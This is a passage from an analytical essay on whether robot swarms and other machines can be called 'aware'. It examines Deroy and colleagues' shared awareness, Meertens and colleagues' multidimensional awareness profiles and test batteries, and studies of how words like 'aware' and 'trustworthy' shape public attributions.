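The idea behind these swarms is more general. *Shared Awareness Across Domain-Specific Artificial Intelligence* (Deroy, Bacciu and colleagues, 2024) addresses the problem that specialised machines often have to work in the same place. Delivery robots from two manufacturers might each do their own job well but get in each other's way because they represent the warehouse floor differently. One solution would be to replace them with a single system that has general intelligence, which some people expect to be conscious. Deroy and colleagues would rather keep the specialised systems, because they use less energy and are easier to explain and regulate, and have them share what they need to work together.

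They argue that this doesn't require consciousness, since most theories say that consciousness brings information together within one organism. They describe three differences between consciousness and shared awareness:

- Shared awareness isn't private. A conscious experience belongs to one subject, who has special access to it, but every member of a group has the same access to what the group shares.
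- It can be transient. Two robots might share their plans only while they are close enough to collide.
- It can be selective. A robot might tell other robots its position, its controller how much charge it has left, and its users how confident it is.

Deroy and colleagues compare this to "selective telepathy". The differences distinguish shared awareness from consciousness, at least as they describe it, but not from shared information. Suppose the robots keep an online spreadsheet of their positions, without battery levels, that all of them can read but consult only when another robot is near. The spreadsheet isn't private, and the robots' use of it is transient and selective, but it isn't aware of anything.

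Deroy and colleagues could reply that sharing has to help the machines coordinate, so the candidate for awareness is the group of robots that uses the spreadsheet. This is a better answer, but it makes the group's awareness depend on what the robots do with the shared information, and a group of simple robots might use it only to swerve.

They also hold that a swarm's awareness of a whole factory floor is an emergent property that we can't reduce to each robot's representation of space. That is plausible if each robot has only a piece of the map, but then it is unclear what can use the whole map. If every robot has access to the whole map, as the first difference suggests, each can use it, and we may not need to ascribe awareness to the swarm as well.

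The 2024 review *The landscape of Collective Awareness in multi-robot systems* reaches the opposite conclusion about swarms. It excludes them from collective awareness because each robot knows so little about the whole. Deroy and colleagues agree that individual robots are typically aware only of their immediate environment, the robots nearby and the people they deal with. As a result, a robot can't easily tell whether it is contributing to the group's work, and a human operator can't easily find out what the swarm is doing. But Deroy and colleagues consider this a problem for engineers to solve rather than a reason to exclude swarms.

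Jones and Hauert's robots show that engineers can solve part of the problem, since each robot can estimate its position relative to the whole swarm. If the review's objection is only that swarm robots know too little, it applies less to these robots than to most. But a robot that knows its place in the swarm may still not know whether the swarm is keeping up with its orders. If someone insisted that a group whose members know about the whole is no longer a swarm, then swarms would lack collective awareness by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise.

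EMERGE's goal, which was harder than building a shared map, was for awareness to arise among machines that start without a common language, such as robots from different manufacturers. Gaussian belief propagation doesn't achieve this because it works only if all the robots interpret the messages in the same way.

### Awareness profiles

Lee and colleagues assumed that their swarm was aware and asked how this affected its performance. Meertens and colleagues want to find out whether a system is aware at all. Their 2026 paper defines awareness as taking in information, keeping it and using it to reach goals. They distinguish two views of what it means to call a system aware. On the capacity view, which they adopt, the claim is about what the system can do. On the transient view, it is about the system's state at a particular time. A robot switched off for the night could still be aware of space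 on the capacity view, but not on the transient view.

The choice between the capacity view and the transient view matters for questions about change. The pedestrians who gave directions to one man and then another could tell two men apart, but about half of them didn't notice the swap. Similarly, a robot that can detect pallets in many conditions may have missed the one in front of it this morning. The capacity view describes the kinds of change a system can register, but to say whether it has registered a particular change, we also need some version of the transient view, which Meertens and colleagues leave for another occasion.

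They set four requirements for evaluating awareness:

- It should suit the system's domain. A test for delivery robots would tell us little about a program that reads medical scans.
- It should have several dimensions, because a system may be good with space and bad with time.
- It should work at any scale, without assuming that the right unit is the single robot.
- It should predict how a system will do at particular tasks, but also support conclusions about more general abilities.

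Awareness scores should suit each system's domain and be comparable across systems, but these requirements conflict. Suppose a mechanical gripper can locate a berry to within a millimetre, and a warehouse robot can locate a box to within 10 cm. If we score each against the needs of its own job, both may get full marks for spatial awareness, but the scores are hard to compare. If we score both in millimetres, the scores are easy to compare but not very meaningful, because the gripper does a hundred times better even though it couldn't find its way down an aisle. Meertens and colleagues accept that comparisons between very different systems will be less detailed. They propose testing the same ability with different tasks, as biologists do when they compare species.

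For robots and other machines with bodies, they suggest five dimensions. The tasks in the last column are examples for a warehouse swarm.

| Dimension | What it concerns | A possible task |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Distance, direction and position | Find a box after someone has rearranged the shelves |
| Temporal | Order, duration and change | Treat an aisle that has just closed differently from one that closed last week |
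| Self-awareness | The system's own physical state | Keep a robot with a weak wheel away from heavy boxes |
| Metacognitive | The system's own processing | Send a second robot to check a doubtful report |
| Agentive | Its possible actions and their limits | Send two robots to lift a box that is too heavy for one |

The list is provisional, and the dimensions may overlap. Tracking a moving forklift involves both space and time, but a neural network could learn to detect how long a sound lasts without any information about space, so the two can occur separately. Meertens and colleagues leave open how far the dimensions depend on one another. The box-moving experiment doesn't settle this, because even if exact locations and diagnoses worked less well together than apart, the reason might have been message length rather than a link between the two kinds of awareness.

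A single task can't establish an ability, so each dimension needs a battery of tasks. Testers should look at reliability (how consistently the system succeeds), robustness (how well it copes with disturbances) and flexibility (how well it copes with new conditions). Suppose they test two swarms on finding boxes:

| | Normal conditions | With one robot disabled | With boxes of a new shape |
|---|---|---|---|
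| Swarm A | 95% | 90% | 20% |
| Swarm B | 80% | 75% | 70% |

The full results suggest that swarm A has a narrow routine for one kind of box and swarm B has a more general ability, although tests under normal conditions alone would favour A. An average would favour B, by 75% to 68%, but it would hide that A is the better choice for a warehouse where the boxes never change. Meertens and colleagues therefore recommend giving each system an awareness profile, with separate results for each dimension and no overall score. They sketch imaginary profiles for a delivery swarm, an agricultural gripper and a network that classifies medical images.

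Evers and colleagues also prefer several dimensions to a yes-or-no verdict, but theirs are dimensions of consciousness. They treat consciousness as a composite with several levels, whose parts, such as awareness, researchers could study and perhaps reproduce separately. Meertens and colleagues start from a machine's job and ask what the machine needs in order to do it. If the box-moving swarm turned out to be good at selecting relevant information and using it for its goals, Evers and colleagues might see this as a step towards reproducing one part of consciousness, provided that the swarm used the information intentionally. For Meertens and colleagues, it would be a fact about the swarm's abilities, with no bearing on whether the swarm is conscious.

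Evers and colleagues begin with human beings, whom everyone agrees are aware, which gives them an independent reason for calling these abilities "awareness". But a human being has one body and one brain, so the comparison is little help in describing fifty robots. The approach of Meertens and colleagues fits swarms much better, but they need a different reason for using the word.

### Awareness or competence?

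The bare definition seems to include McCarthy's thermostat, which takes in the temperature, keeps a record of whether the room was last too cold or too hot, and uses both to reach its goal. Meertens and colleagues reply that awareness requires reliable, general abilities as well as processing information for a goal. A thermostat can't adapt its response, cope with varied conditions or combine the temperature with other information.

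An engineer could improve the thermostat in each of these respects. A modern one might learn how quickly the house warms up, allow for the weather forecast, and use the location of the owner's phone to predict when she will be home. Meertens and colleagues can consistently say that such a thermostat has a little awareness in one or two dimensions, since they think awareness comes in degrees. But they don't specify the minimum needed to decide whether a system is aware at all.

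A supermarket barcode scanner is a harder case. It reads labels at any angle, in any light, and on crumpled packets, including labels for products that didn't exist when the manufacturer built it. Its success is reliable, general and not a coincidence. Still, the scanner only sends a number to the till, much as the fuel sensor only lights a lamp. It seems competent at reading labels without being aware of them.

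Meertens and colleagues could exclude the scanner because it doesn't combine the label with other information. They mention combining information when they explain what the thermostat lacks, but it isn't part of what they mean by an ability, which depends on how reliably and widely a system succeeds. If they need it to exclude the scanner, they should make it a separate condition, and their account would then be much closer to the view that awareness is global availability. Without that condition, they have described competence in using information about the surroundings. Evers and colleagues warn against defining a property and then announcing its discovery, and their warning would apply to anyone who measured this competence and reported it as awareness.

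Meertens and colleagues might answer that the distinction doesn't matter for their purposes, because an operator who wants to know if a swarm will cope with a blocked aisle needs to know how competent it is. This is a good defence of the test batteries, but not a reason to call what they measure awareness.

### Is this behaviourism?

Behaviourists held that psychology should study behaviour, not hidden mental states, and some philosophers went further and identified mental states with dispositions to behave. Meertens and colleagues acknowledge that their approach looks similar, since testers judge awareness mainly by what a system does. They say this is a choice of method, made to avoid assuming which mechanisms awareness needs, because these probably differ between systems. They accept that a system's architecture will matter in the end.

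The reply is reasonable, but their account already depends on mechanisms more than it suggests. They require success to be non-coincidental, partly to exclude systems that have memorised the answers or are gaming the test. Block's lookup table would pass every task in a battery, and can be excluded only because of how it arrives at its answers. This means that the account isn't behaviourist, but also that a battery of tasks can't be enough. A tester who finds that a swarm copes with a new shape of box also has to check that no programmer wrote a rule for that shape.

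### What switching off an ability shows

Since engineers can open their own robots, they can go beyond observing behaviour and switch an ability off. If the swarm then does worse, the ability was contributing something. Meertens and colleagues recommend comparisons of this kind for finding the best design, and for that purpose they work well. Whether they reveal awareness is another matter, because they also measure something simpler:

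value of information = average performance with it − average performance without it

Suppose a box is somewhere on a floor of 400 square metres, and a robot can search one square metre per second. Without any information about the box's location, the robot needs 200 seconds on average to find it. If the robot is told which quarter of the floor the box is in, it needs 50 seconds on average, a saving of 150. Telling it the exact location saves nearly 50 more, not counting driving time. We can calculate these savings without deciding whether the robot is aware of the box.

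The same experiment would work on a thermostat. If we disconnect its metal strip from the switch, the house will soon be too cold or too hot. By this reasoning, the thermostat's awareness of the temperature improves its performance, although Meertens and colleagues deny that it has any awareness. Lee and colleagues avoid this mistake because they start by assuming that awareness is present, but results like theirs can't be used as evidence for that assumption.

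A different experiment could provide some evidence by giving every robot the same information and varying only which processes can use it. In one swarm, only the routine that fetches boxes would receive their exact locations. In the other, the locations would also be available for planning, for messages to staff and for any program added later. The two swarms might fetch boxes equally fast. The experimenters would then ask both to clear a path for a fire crew, a task that nobody had prepared them for. If only the second swarm used the locations to move the right boxes, the amount of information couldn't explain the difference. The result would show that the second swarm could put the information to a new use.

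According to EMERGE's official report for October 2023 to March 2025, the project turned its ideas into tools for monitoring and controlling awareness in swarms, and demonstrated them with warehouse robots, soft robots, and robot arms that work alongside people. EMERGE also lists a document on the conditions that lead to different "resolutions" of awareness, with simulated examples. The report gives no measurements from the demonstrations and doesn't mention a test that separates awareness from the value of information.

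### How the public understands "aware"

Someone who hears that a robot is aware of its broken wheel may think the robot feels pain. Meertens and colleagues chose "awareness" over "consciousness" partly to avoid such inferences, which can affect how much people trust a machine and whether they think it has moral status. But "awareness" will cause the same confusion if the public doesn't understand it as the researchers intend.

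Meertens and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming of what people believe about language models. About a third of the participants denied that such a model could have any experience. People who used the models more attributed more experience to them, and participants tended to overestimate how willing others were to attribute experience to them. Meertens and colleagues see these results as a reason for caution about the word "consciousness". But if using machines leads people to attribute experience to them, changing the researchers' vocabulary may not make much difference.

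*The awareness attribution scale* (Sarda-Gou, Ciupinska and Wykowska, 2025) introduced a questionnaire that measures how much awareness people attribute to various entities, including artificial ones. Because it measures opinions, a high score is no evidence that a robot is aware. But researchers could use it to test the claim that "awareness" is a neutral word. They could show participants the same film of a robot finding a fault in its wheel, and tell half of them that it "detects" the fault and the other half that it "is aware of" the fault. Participants would then complete the questionnaire and say whether the robot could feel pain and whether it would be wrong to smash it. If "aware" raised the awareness scores without making people more likely to answer yes to the questions about pain and smashing, Meertens and colleagues would have good evidence for their choice of word. If it also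 made those answers more likely, the word would carry the same associations as "conscious", though less obviously.

EMERGE researchers John Dorsch and Ophelia Deroy studied a similar effect with other words in an experiment published in 2025. They had people read guidelines that described the AI in cars as either "trustworthy" or "reliable". The choice of word made no significant difference to how people judged particular situations, but those who had read "trustworthy" thought the technology was easier to use and more benevolent. A car can be reliable without being benevolent, so the word "trustworthy" had led people to attribute a quality to the car that its engineers hadn't built. EMERGE reports that its experiments on ethical risks had more than 3,000 participants and led to guidelines on trust, transparency and robustness.

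Awareness profiles could reduce the problem, because their entries are more specific than the word "aware". If a manufacturer says its swarm can locate boxes to within 10 cm and detect a weak wheel but not a blocked sensor, a warehouse manager knows what to rely on and what to check. She is also less likely to wonder whether the robots are suffering than if the brochure had called them aware.
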